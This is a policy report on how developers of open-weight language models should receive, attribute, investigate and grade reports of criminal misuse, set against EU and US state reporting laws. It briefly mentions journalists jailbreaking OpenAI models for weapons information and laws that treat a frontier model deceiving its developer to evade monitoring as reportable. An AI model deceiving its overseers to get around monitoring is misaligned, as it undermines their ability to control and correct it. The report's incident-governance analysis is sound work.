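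The California and New York laws may not survive in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that they could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that go beyond a minimal national standard.

### Whether a small open-weight model is covered

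A developer can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Each parameter needs about six operations per token, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

Training a model with eight billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁴, operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American threshold. The developer would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and about 2,000 trillion to reach the American one. The exact amount of text that IBM used for a Granite model of this size is therefore unlikely to affect whether the model falls below both thresholds.

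Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. EU law would require its developer to report serious incidents, but the laws of the three states would not.

The American laws also have a revenue test, which only separates "large frontier developers" from other frontier developers. IBM, with annual revenue far above $500 million, would easily meet it, but a company that has never trained a frontier model is neither kind of developer, whatever its revenue. A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model does have to report incidents, although the fines in New York and Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

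Even a company that trains frontier models must report only incidents that concern those models. If it also publishes a small open-weight model and criminals misuse that model, these laws do not require it to report the misuse. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models. The wording is awkward because every part of the definition of a critical safety incident refers to a frontier model, but the intention is clear enough for developers to act on. New York's law has no equivalent provision.

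Under an earlier version of the New York law, a smaller model could count as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million on distillation, which means training it to reproduce the abilities of a larger one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The law as amended in March 2026 has no such rule.

The laws in California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power to train a frontier model. A small firm that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has not done this, so it is probably not a frontier developer. The wording in Illinois is a little looser but seems to have the same aim. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law also does not cover companies that only host models or build applications on them.

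The original developer might still have to report misuse of the derivative if the altered copy counts as one of "its" frontier models. New York's governor seems to have expected such reports. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she wrote when signing the first version of the law that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amended law does not include this statement, so a developer can reasonably state what it doesn't know but cannot point to a provision that excuses an incomplete report.

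### Realised and potential harm

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, has published non-binding definitions of AI incidents that influence those who write the rules. In its draft guidance, the European Commission aims to align incident monitoring under the AI Act with the OECD's framework wherever possible.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or other legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if the harm is more severe, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly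 lead to an incident.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* compares these terms with the Act's own. They are closely similar, but two differences matter for misuse. The OECD expressly mentions the *use* of a system, so an incident can clearly involve a model that is working as its developer intended. It also includes harm to communities, which is missing from the AI Act's list and naturally describes what a misinformation campaign does.

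Public databases often blur the distinction between an incident and a hazard, though it is easy to draw on paper. In January 2026 the OECD's own incident monitor added an entry called *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*. According to the entry, researchers at the security firms SentinelOne and Censys found that hackers were exploiting thousands of open-source language models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material.

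The monitor classifies this as an incident because of "realized harms". According to its AI-generated explanation, however, the underlying article describes no single event, and the models are being exploited in ways that "cause or could cause harm". The entry gives no victim, attack date or amount lost. If criminals are using the models as described, some people have almost certainly been hurt, but Meta and Google could not learn from the entry who was hurt or which copy of a model was involved. The entry is a reason to start an investigation, but it is not enough to conclude that a particular misuse incident took place.

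The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse, includes a case in which the harm was only potential, *Incident 1238*. In October 2025, NBC News reporters used a publicly documented jailbreak to get dangerous answers about weapons from four OpenAI models, two of them open-weight. The entry lists the general public among the parties allegedly harmed, though its summary mentions no attack, injury or loss.

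The NBC case is a hazard in the OECD's terms. It would not meet IBM's definition, because no harm followed, and it is not a serious incident under the AI Act. The American laws would not require a report either. Under those laws, expert-level help with such weapons can create a catastrophic risk, but the developer must report the risk only if it materialises. Yet the findings were useful to OpenAI, which promised further safeguards. They should also concern people who run downloaded copies of the two open-weight models, because OpenAI cannot fix those copies.

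Lawmakers have considered requiring developers to report some events before any harm occurs. Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, a "safety incident" included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law keeps this increased-risk test only for a model's deception of its developer. The EU's Code uses the term "near miss" for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories need not report a near miss by itself, but when they report a serious incident, they must include any patterns of near misses that seem connected to it.

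### Misuse outside the law, and legal duties outside a harm test

AI-specific laws do not require developers that publish only small models to report misuse, however severe, so unless another law applies, only a voluntary policy would prompt a report. If intruders used an eight-billion-parameter IBM model to shut down a water supply permanently, IBM's policy would probably apply, but neither the AI Office nor any of the three states could demand a report from IBM.

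The laws also leave gaps for larger models. Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses an open-weight frontier model to break into a ministry and copy its files, with officers directing each step. If the model's developer had signed the EU's Code, it would probably have to report this within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. It would have no duty to report it in California, New York or Illinois, because humans supervised the attack and nobody was hurt. A fraud that takes $20 million from pensioners is also far below the American threshold, and in the EU the duty to report it would depend on whether the losses amount to serious harm to property. A developer that considers such cases critical has to say so in its own policy.

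A policy that requires realised harm would also miss some events that the law makes reportable. The clearest example is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which the American laws make reportable even if the developer notices in time and nobody is harmed. For an open-weight model, this would mostly apply to copies that the developer runs itself, since the laws refer to deceiving the developer, not customers or people who download the weights. Another example, at least under the EU's Code, is the theft of unreleased weights, which can happen to developers of open-weight models before they publish a model.

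The EU's Code also requires a signatory to report a death if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the death. IBM's definition covers use that "leads to" harm, which staff could reasonably read as requiring IBM to establish the connection first. A ten-day legal deadline might pass before they did so.

A developer with both large and small models should therefore check for legal duties as soon as a report arrives, before assessing whether the harm is material. The person who receives the report needs to know which of the company's models were trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. They also need to know whom to call if someone's life may be in danger, because a frontier developer may then have only 24 hours to report the incident.

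## Receiving a report and showing that the model's use led to the harm

After the person who receives a report has checked for legal deadlines, the developer has to find out whether the harm occurred, whether one of its models was used, and whether that use led to the harm. For an open-weight model, other people hold nearly all the evidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance that covers such reports, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. The current text is a second draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no step after public comments closed on 15 March 2025. The draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which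 excludes an eight-billion-parameter Granite, but a developer can follow its advice on reports for a model of any size.

### Who can report, and what to ask them

In the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), NIST recommended protecting employees who raise concerns inside the company. In the 2025 draft, it also advises developers to set up channels for the public to report misuse, to consider outsiders' concerns promptly, and to "protect and reward" people who report problems. This change is useful to developers of open-weight models, whose own employees will seldom see any misuse.

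People who report misuse tend to know different parts of what happened. Victims know what they lost and when, but rarely how the criminals wrote their emails. A security firm may have the criminals' files, a hosting site may have the name of the account that posted a derivative, and a service provider may have the prompts. A government agency may know who was behind an operation but be unable to show its evidence, and a journalist may have promised to protect a source. The developer may therefore receive several reports of one event without realising it, and should compare dates, victims and files before opening a new case.

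Suppose that a gang writes to pensioners in the name of their pension provider and persuades them to move their savings to a "safe" account. In March, 100 people lose $4,000 each. Their bank hires a security firm, and the police seize a server that the gang had rented and let the firm examine it. The firm finds a language model there and reports it to IBM. A usable form would ask for the following:

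| Field | What to ask | Answer in the pension fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened, and how do you know? | A gang posed as a pension provider; the bank and the police have the records |
| Date | When did it happen, and when did you find out? | 1 to 31 March; found on 9 April |
| Harm | Who lost what? Is it still going on? | 100 people lost $400,000 in total; the bank has blocked the accounts |
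| Evidence of the model | Which model do you suspect, and why? | A model file on the server, a program that calls it, and 55 saved emails |
| Evidence of the actor | Who do you think did it, and why? | Bank accounts and phone numbers, to follow by secure upload |
| Confidentiality | What may we pass on or publish, and to whom? | Do not name the bank; the police want no publicity before an arrest |

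Only the questions about the event and the harm should be required. A pensioner can answer those, and her report should be accepted even if she can't name the model. Evidence about the actor should be submitted through a separate, secure channel because it will contain personal data, which IBM tells people to leave out under its current programme.

The developer should ask for original files instead of screenshots, since an email's hidden header shows when it was sent and through which servers. Staff should calculate each file's hash when they receive it. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, so staff can later show that the evidence hasn't changed since it arrived.

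NIST advises developers to define which misuse events they will report, put verified reports into a common format, and share them with incident databases and other developers. It does not list the fields that a report should contain. It gives the OECD's incident monitor as an example of a common format, but an entry there can lack a victim, a date and an amount lost. A developer that copied this format without adding those details would find it hard to investigate the reports it received.

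### Finding out which model was used

The code of a program that uses a language model usually contains the model's name and the address where the program sends its requests. If the address belongs to a commercial service, the investigator knows which company to ask for records. If it points back to the machine running the program, the model ran locally. The name is weaker evidence because anyone can rename a model, and a programmer may leave an old name in the code after switching models. The gang's program calls a model named "pension-writer", but no published model has that name.

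On a seized server, the investigator can examine the model itself. If the hash of its file matches that of a file IBM published, the two files are identical. A mismatch does not rule out Granite, because compressing the model, converting it to another format or fine-tuning it changes the hash. The investigator can then read the configuration file that usually accompanies a model. It gives the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and sometimes the name of the model it was derived from.

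The investigator can also compare the models' weights directly. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares Llama 2 with six models that other people fine-tuned from it. The similarity score was 0.998 for a model fine-tuned on five million tokens and 0.939 for one fine-tuned on 13 billion, but only 0.505 for one fine-tuned on 700 billion. Few criminals can afford to train on 700 billion tokens, so if the police have the gang's copy, comparing weights has a good chance of revealing which model it was fine-tuned from.

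Finding Granite on the server does not prove that the gang used it for the fraud. Leftover prompts and replies are better evidence. If a log contains an instruction to write as a pension provider, followed by the exact email that a victim received, the model almost certainly wrote the email. The investigator can test this by running the same instruction on the seized copy. If the gang had random variation switched off and the investigator uses the same setting, the model should give the same or nearly the same reply.

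Logs may also contain the formatting marks that separate a user's text from the model's. Many model families use different marks, though some share them, so the marks can help narrow down which model was used even when the model file is gone.

When criminals rent a model from a hosting company, the company's records may show which account sent each request, to which model and at what time. An investigator can compare those times with when the emails were sent. Even a company that kept such records may refuse to hand them over without a court order.

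### Fingerprints from a model's behaviour

Sometimes an investigator can query a suspect model but cannot inspect its weights, for example when a fraudster's chatbot is still running on an unknown server. Statistical fingerprinting may then help, by comparing the model's behaviour with that of a known model to estimate whether one derives from the other.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, compare how two models react to typing errors. They send both models the openings of four programming tasks, along with four versions of each in which they have swapped neighbouring letters in five words. They collect ten replies to every query, or 200 from each model. A separate program converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the researchers calculate how the average reply changes with each set of errors. That gives 16 changes per model. The score for the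 pair is

τ = (1/16) Σ (aᵢ − ā) · (bᵢ − b̄),

where aᵢ is the change in the known model's replies to altered query i, bᵢ is the change in the suspect's replies to the same query, and ā and b̄ are the two models' average changes. Subtracting the averages removes whatever a model does in response to any typing error. The score is high if particular errors push both models' replies in the same direction, as one would expect when one model inherited its habits from the other.

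Han and colleagues tested this method on 13 known models and 149 suspect models, which included fine-tuned and compressed versions as well as unrelated models. It detected about 40 per cent of the true derivatives when the threshold was set so that it wrongly linked no more than 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. In an earlier test on the same benchmark, a method that requires access to a model's internals detected about 63 per cent.

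Even if a test wrongly flags only 1 per cent of unrelated chatbots, most of its positive results can still be false. Suppose that IBM tests 1,000 suspicious chatbots, of which ten derive from Granite. It would correctly identify about four of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990, so more than two thirds of the flagged chatbots would not derive from Granite. A positive result is much stronger evidence if IBM tests a single chatbot because a police report already points to Granite.

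Recognising a derivative is also harder than recognising a standard release. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the LLMmap method can tell 42 known model versions apart with eight questions. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, it detected only about 25 per cent of derivatives at the same 1 per cent error rate.

Models can also resemble each other without being related. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of two independent medical models that produce similar answers because they cover the same field. The paper proposes measuring how often the suspect model and its possible parent produce the same next word, then checking that the suspect model agrees significantly less often with a set of control models known to be unrelated. For a chatbot that writes about pensions, good controls would be other models tuned for financial writing. The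 paper does not cover cases where a fine-tuner deliberately disguises a model.

Unlike most outsiders, a developer knows the order in which its model was trained on the data, and can use that order as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model memorizes later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a large sample of the training data, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the texts' position in the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model with no connection to that training run should show no such pattern.

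The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, with between one billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a pattern as strong as the one they found would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tests of an unrelated model. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Granite's smaller models are similar in size, so IBM could probably use this method if it recorded the training order. IBM would learn that the gang's model came from Granite, but not what the gang did with it.

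### Why a text seldom shows which model wrote it

Victims and journalists often have only the text. Researchers can identify the model that wrote it, with some success, from its habits of wording and layout. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) collected replies to 799 prompts from eight models of different families and trained a program to identify which model wrote each reply. The program was right 81 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent after the researchers had another model paraphrase the replies and then removed the formatting, punctuation and capital letters. With only 50 words of this altered text, it was between 22 and 27 per cent.

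Even the 81 per cent would not carry over to a real investigation. The program always picked one of the eight models, so it would be wrong about any email that came from another source. A real email could come from any of more than two million models on Hugging Face, from a closed service or from a person.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. When Modarres and colleagues had the program choose between two Llama models, it was right 61 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But it could tell a Mistral model from a smaller model distilled from it more than 99 per cent of the time. An investigator may therefore confuse two models from the same family, or fail to see that a derivative comes from Granite because its text no longer resembles Granite's.

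The program's accuracy also depends on the prompt. In one test, it identified the author of 88 per cent of creative texts but only 36 per cent of texts that a model had rewritten from an original. A fraudster who pastes in a real letter from a pension provider and asks for small changes leaves few traces of the model's style. Modarres and colleagues warn against using their method as the only basis for decisions about individuals.

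Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to detect a developer's model from text alone. One of their methods searches the text for phrases from the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens to give reliable results, even for an unmodified model, whereas the 55 emails on the gang's server, at 200 words each, come to perhaps 15,000. Another method requires the developer to repeat the last part of the training run with the data in a different order. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter model, the typical result was strong, but a quarter of the trials did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In tests with very small models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data.

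Code may be easier to trace to a particular model than prose. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a program that distinguished code by two closely related OpenAI models with more than 97 per cent accuracy. The program was again choosing from a short list, and *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) leaves both unknown models and deliberate disguise to future research. A match based on text or code is a good reason to ask a host for its records, but it is too weak to support a public accusation.

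### Four ways to read "leads to"

Suppose the investigation has gone well. The gang's accounts show that in February it paid two people a total of $6,000 to write emails and robbed 20 pensioners by email. In March it replaced the writers with a fine-tuned copy of Granite, which cost $500 to run, and robbed 80 pensioners by email. The gang also robbed 20 people by telephone each month. For the March calls, it used the model only to alphabetize the list of names.

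How much of March's $400,000 loss did the use of Granite lead to? The answer depends on how one reads IBM's wording.

| Reading | Result for March | Loss counted |
|---|---|---|
| The harm would not have happened otherwise | 60 victims if the gang would have kept its writers; 5 if it would have used another model | $240,000 or $20,000 |
| The model contributed substantially | 80 victims of the emails | $320,000 |
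| The model made the harm cheaper or larger | 60 more victims than in February; writing cost per email victim down from $300 to $6.25 | $240,000 |
| The model was merely present | All 100 victims | $400,000 |

The strictest reading counts only harm that would not have happened without the model. This fits the everyday meaning of "cause", but someone has to judge what the gang would have done without Granite, which no log can show. If the gang would have kept paying its two writers, 60 people lost savings in March that they would otherwise have kept. If it would have downloaded another free model and robbed 75 people with slightly worse emails, Granite made a difference to only five.

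This reading also gives an absurd result when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose the gang had sent every victim two emails, one written by Granite and one by another model, and either email alone would have been enough to make the victim lose money. Each developer could truthfully say that the victims would have lost their money without its model, so neither model would count as a cause.

Asking whether the model made the harm cheaper or larger avoids some of this, because one can compare February's accounts with March's. But this test would also cover a gang that robbed the same 20 people as before and only saved $5,500 on writers. That seems too broad for a policy about harm to victims, because the gang's savings don't affect them. The comparison can also mislead. If the gang bought a longer list of addresses in March, the list may explain some of the 60 additional victims.

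The model's mere presence in a crime is the easiest standard to prove and the least useful. It would make Granite a cause of the telephone frauds because it sorted a list, which any spreadsheet could do. A developer that counted such cases would soon record many crimes in which its model made no real difference.

The remaining reading, substantial contribution, is probably the best one for a developer to adopt. The investigator names the task that the model performed and asks whether the harm depended on it. The email frauds depended on a convincing email, which Granite wrote, while the telephone frauds did not depend on alphabetical order. The investigator can check this against logs and victims' inboxes, without guessing what would have happened in March if the model had not been used. The test also works when two models were involved, since both wrote emails that would have worked. It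 is also close to the phrase "materially contribute" in the American laws.

Whether a contribution is "substantial" remains a matter of judgement. NIST points out that serious harm often results from a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with. The gang also needed addresses, bank accounts and people to move the money. If Granite had only corrected the spelling in emails that the gang's staff had written, reasonable people could disagree about whether it contributed enough. The finding should therefore describe what the model did, so that readers can judge its contribution for themselves.

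### The argument from marginal risk

A developer might object that the gang could have used any of a dozen other models. This is the marginal-risk argument, that we should judge a model by the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. In 2024, NIST advised developers to estimate how much a model would increase the scale, lower the cost or improve the effectiveness of malicious activity, compared with the alternatives. The 2025 draft covers only the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, and NIST's announcement of the draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, presents this emphasis as one of the main changes.

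The argument has merit. If the gang would have switched to another model the same afternoon, withholding Granite would have protected only five people, not 80. A developer that ignores such switching will overestimate how much harm it can prevent, and may deprive hospitals and small firms of a useful model while barely hindering criminals. NIST also observes that criminals may already have tools that suit them better.

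Eighty people lost their savings after reading emails generated with Granite. Granite's use still led to that harm even if another model could have produced the same emails.

Comparing each model with existing tools can also hide harm that several models cause together. Suppose that four free models are equally good at writing such emails. Each adds nothing to what the other three can do, so all four developers could report that they had caused no additional harm. Yet the gang would have robbed 60 fewer people by email if none of the four had existed. The comparison also becomes more lenient over time, because each newly released model becomes one of the existing tools that developers compare the next model with.

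Both sides are right, but about different decisions. Before a release, a developer is choosing whether to publish, and only the difference between the two outcomes should affect that choice. After an incident, the developer is recording something that happened. It can note that other models would have served the gang nearly as well, and use that note when planning the next release, but it should not refuse to record the incident for that reason. A developer that follows the 2025 draft strictly could argue otherwise, because the draft's limit on scope makes no exception for incident reports. Such a developer would be wise to state in its own policy which comparison, if any, it applies.

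### When the model is a derivative

The gang used a version of IBM's Granite that somebody had fine-tuned to write warm, reassuring letters to older people. IBM's policy leaves open whether this counts as use of Granite.

It helps to separate what belongs in the record from who is to blame. There is a good case for recording misuse of any model that contains Granite's weights, however much others have changed it. A derivative usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, and if fine-tuned models were exempt, a criminal could avoid the policy with an afternoon of fine-tuning. IBM is also well placed to notice when differently named models used in several frauds all came from the same release.

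Blame depends on what the fine-tuner changed. To find out, investigators can give the prompts from the gang's log to both the original model and the derivative. If the original writes equally convincing emails, the fine-tuning made little difference, and IBM learns that its own model can write them. If the original refuses and the derivative complies, the fine-tuner probably removed a safeguard. If the original tries but writes clumsy emails, most of the skill came from the fine-tuner. NIST likewise accepts that developers may share responsibility with those who adapt their models, since the adapters' design decisions also affect the risk.

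A copy of Granite that someone has only compressed or converted to another format should count as the original, because nobody has tried to change what it does. If someone has merged several fine-tuned versions of Granite, IBM should record the case and name all the versions it can identify. A model trained only on Granite's outputs contains none of Granite's weights, and most people would not say that someone using it is using Granite.

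NIST advises developers who publish weights to keep a channel for learning about misuse, and to work with hosting sites against versions that people distribute to make misuse easier. The record should therefore include the derivative's name, its page if it has one, and the account that posted it. Hugging Face can then find the model even if IBM decides that the fine-tuner was entirely to blame.

### How certain is the finding?

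Investigations of open-weight models will often end without proof. If the developer can only answer yes or no, it will either reject cases that are probably real or announce cases that turn out to be false. Graded levels of confidence avoid this, provided that staff rate the model's identity and the causal link separately. A developer could use a scale like this one:

| Level | Which model was it? | Did its use lead to the harm? |
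|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The weights match a known model or a clear descendant of it | Saved outputs match what reached the victims, and the harm depended on them |
| Probable | Code names the model, and host records or other evidence agree | The model was doing the relevant task at the right time, but no saved output matches |
| Possible | Only a fingerprint of text or replies, or one person's word | The wrongdoers had the model, but nobody knows what they used it for |
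| Unsupported | A claim without evidence | A claim without evidence |

In the pension fraud, a match between the gang's weights and Granite's would confirm that the gang's model came from Granite. The 55 saved emails match what 55 victims received, which confirms the link between the model's use and $220,000 of the losses. The other 25 email victims received similar messages on the same days, but the gang had deleted its copies, so the link is probable for their $100,000. The investigators know what part the model played in the $80,000 that people lost by telephone, and it was too small for those losses to count.

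The two ratings should not be averaged. If staff are 70 per cent sure that the model was Granite and, assuming it was, 70 per cent sure that its use led to the harm, they should be only 49 per cent sure of both. A case with two "probable" ratings may therefore be more likely false than true, and a summary that calls the whole finding probable would overstate the evidence.

NIST suggests sharing verified reports but does not say how much proof makes a report verified. A developer that shares a report should include the ratings and the reasons for them, so that the recipient can judge it. It should also keep the files from cases it rates as only possible, because a later report about a model with the same hash may include the missing logs.

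## Setting the threshold of material harm

Once investigators have linked a model to a harm, someone has to decide whether the harm is serious enough for the policy to apply. A developer can leave this to its executives' judgement, set numerical thresholds in advance, or have staff rate each case on a severity scale that covers several kinds of harm. IBM chose executive judgement, but it could borrow much from the other two methods and still leave the final decision to its executives.

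### Judgement by executives

IBM's executives are to consider the "relevance and significance" of the misuse, but IBM defines neither word. Relevance might mean relevance to Granite, to IBM's customers or to the public. A fraud against pensioners with no connection to IBM would have little relevance to its customers but high relevance to the public.

Judgement still has advantages. Nobody can list every harm in advance, and executives can weigh facts that a form would leave out, such as whether the victims were children or whether the attackers are likely to strike again. They also have the authority to take engineers off other work. A developer that has never handled a misuse case has no past decisions to base sensible numerical thresholds on, so it makes sense to start with judgement.

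The drawback is that outsiders can't predict the decision or show that it was wrong. A security firm doesn't know whether its report is worth filing, and if new executives decide a similar case differently a year later, both decisions comply with the policy.

Before releasing a Granite model, IBM tests it on AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers, and holds it back if it scores below 0.8. IBM can run that test itself, but after a release it depends on other people for the facts. That is a fair reason to rely less on numbers, but not to go without written criteria.

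### What "material" means to investors

Executives of a listed company such as IBM will know the word "material" mainly from US securities law, where it has a long history. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what a company must tell its shareholders before they vote, the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact would significantly change the "total mix" of information available.

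In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court extended this test to people buying and selling shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely denied that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. Because merger talks often fail, the Court had to decide when an uncertain event is material. It held that this depends on the event's probability weighed against its magnitude. Talks with only a modest chance of success can be material, because a merger is about the largest event that can happen to a small company.

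Part of this reasoning carries over to misuse. Suppose intruders shut down a hospital's computers and doctors won't know for a month whether a delayed patient has suffered lasting damage. Executives can weigh the likelihood and severity of that damage now instead of waiting a month to respond. But IBM's definition requires harm that has happened, so they should use probability only when they are unsure what the misuse has already done. If they also counted harm that might follow from some future attack, every hazard with a bad enough worst case would become a critical incident.

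US securities regulators have also considered whether a percentage can replace judgement. Accountants often treated an error of less than 5 per cent as immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted such a figure as a first step but not as the whole analysis. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a crime. The staff also told companies to consider errors both individually and together, so that a company could not split a large error into several small ones.

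The investor's point of view does not carry over. A reasonable investor wants to know how an event will affect the company, and the same event matters less to a bigger company. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) found that share prices fell on average after companies disclosed material cyber incidents, and fell further at smaller companies. The $400,000 that the fraud took from 100 pensioners is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of IBM's annual revenue of more than $60 billion, and IBM would not bear the loss. A liability of that size could put a start-up with revenue of $2 million out of business, but the pensioners lose $4,000 each in either case.

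The two tests can also differ in the other direction. An embarrassing news story about Granite might worry investors although nobody was hurt. The SEC is leaning further towards the investor's point of view under its present chair, Paul Atkins. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), he wants materiality, meaning financial importance to investors, to be the only standard for disclosure. IBM's definition refers to "real-world harm", so its executives should look at what happened to the victims. A sentence in the footnote saying so would prevent the easy mistake of applying the investor test.

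### How companies have judged their own cyber incidents

The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents provides the best evidence of how executives apply a materiality test under pressure. A listed company that suffers an incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to describe it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the public notice companies file about important events. A company may also report an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01, "Other Events", without calling it material.

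At first, companies used Item 1.05 liberally. Of the first 11 to file, only one identified a material operational disruption in its initial filing, according to the law firm Debevoise, which tracks the filings (2024). In May 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material and to disclose others elsewhere. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a clear shift to Item 8.01 afterward.

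By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five in both groups, according to a Debevoise count reported in ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC cybersecurity 8-K disclosure two-year tracker 2026* (2026). So at most five of the 50 could have later declared the same incident material. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) found a similar pattern after using a language model to sort nearly 300,000 filings by content. Of the 309 filings about cyber incidents, 48 used Item 1.05. Some of the 309 were older than the rule, but about two thirds of those filed after it took effect also used other headings.

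Most of the incidents behind these figures may have been minor. In August 2026, for example, the clothing company Levi Strauss reported under Item 8.01 that someone had tricked their way into three employees' computers, according to a data vendor's table, *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*. Or companies may be using the voluntary heading to appear open while avoiding a formal finding. Nobody can tell which from the counts alone, and companies rarely publish their reasoning. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that the law firm Paul Hastings studied 75 filings by 48 companies and found that fewer than 10 per cent of the companies specified the material impact.

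In the early filings, when the obvious danger was a penalty for filing late, some companies declared incidents material before they had found any material effect. This suggests that executives aren't always inclined to withhold disclosure. IBM's executives, however, face no penalty for deciding late or for deciding that a harm was immaterial, so they are under pressure not to disclose.

Paul Hastings also found that companies made 32 per cent of the filings within four days of discovering the incident, and another 46 per cent five to eight days after. A company can evidently decide in about a week. The study could not include companies that were still deliberating or had decided to say nothing, so the typical decision may take longer.

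The rule was still in force in May 2026, when BCLP's *Cyber-Ready Boards* (2026) advised company directors on it, but it has persistent opponents. A resolution in Congress to overturn it failed (DLA Piper, *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*, 2025), and in April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind it (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). A developer borrowing from the rule should copy the useful parts into its own policy rather than cite the rule by number.

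### Fixed numbers

European network-security law offers a model for a numerical threshold. The NIS2 Directive requires companies that run important services to report significant incidents. Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, adopted in October 2024, defines "significant" for digital businesses such as cloud providers, online marketplaces and social networks. An incident is significant if, among other things, it has caused or could cause:

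- a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower;
- a person's death;
- considerable damage to a person's health.

Further thresholds apply to each type of business. A cloud provider must report if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if more than 5 per cent of its users in the EU, or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller, have limited access for over an hour.

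With rules like these, two companies with the same facts should classify an incident the same way. An engineer on night duty can classify it without consulting an executive, and an outsider who knows the facts can check the result.

However, a developer would have to adapt these figures. The €500,000 threshold applies to the company's own loss, and IBM loses almost nothing when a criminal misuses a downloaded copy of Granite, so the developer would have to count the victims' losses instead. It would also have to drop the 5 per cent alternative, which lowers the threshold for any company with a turnover below €10 million, regardless of how much the victims lost.

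The developer will also learn of those losses second-hand, and early figures are often wrong. If the limit is $500,000 and the first estimate is $450,000, the developer should not close the case. The EU's wording, "could cause", lets staff act on a reasonable estimate before the final total is known.

### Severity scales

A severity scale lets staff compare harms that have no common unit. The first step is to classify the harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a framework for this in 2023. The analyst identifies the AI system, the person or thing harmed, the harm itself, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The analyst then records whether the harm is tangible, such as an injury or a financial loss, or intangible, such as a loss of privacy, and whether it has happened or only might happen.

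This sorts harms without ranking them. An earlier CSET scheme for the AI Incident Database ranked them as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. Roughly, an annoyance was negligible, an injury was moderate, and many deaths were critical. But the levels also covered harm that nearly occurred, so a near-collision could rank as high as a collision. IBM would have to remove the near misses to use this scale.

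The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports of each incident in the same database and score its severity separately for different kinds of harm. This allows the tracker to rate many cases in the same way. However, the reports are mostly news stories, so a harm that no journalist mentioned is likely to get a low score or none. The ratings are useful for studying trends, but a developer who has a victim's bank records should rely on those records instead.

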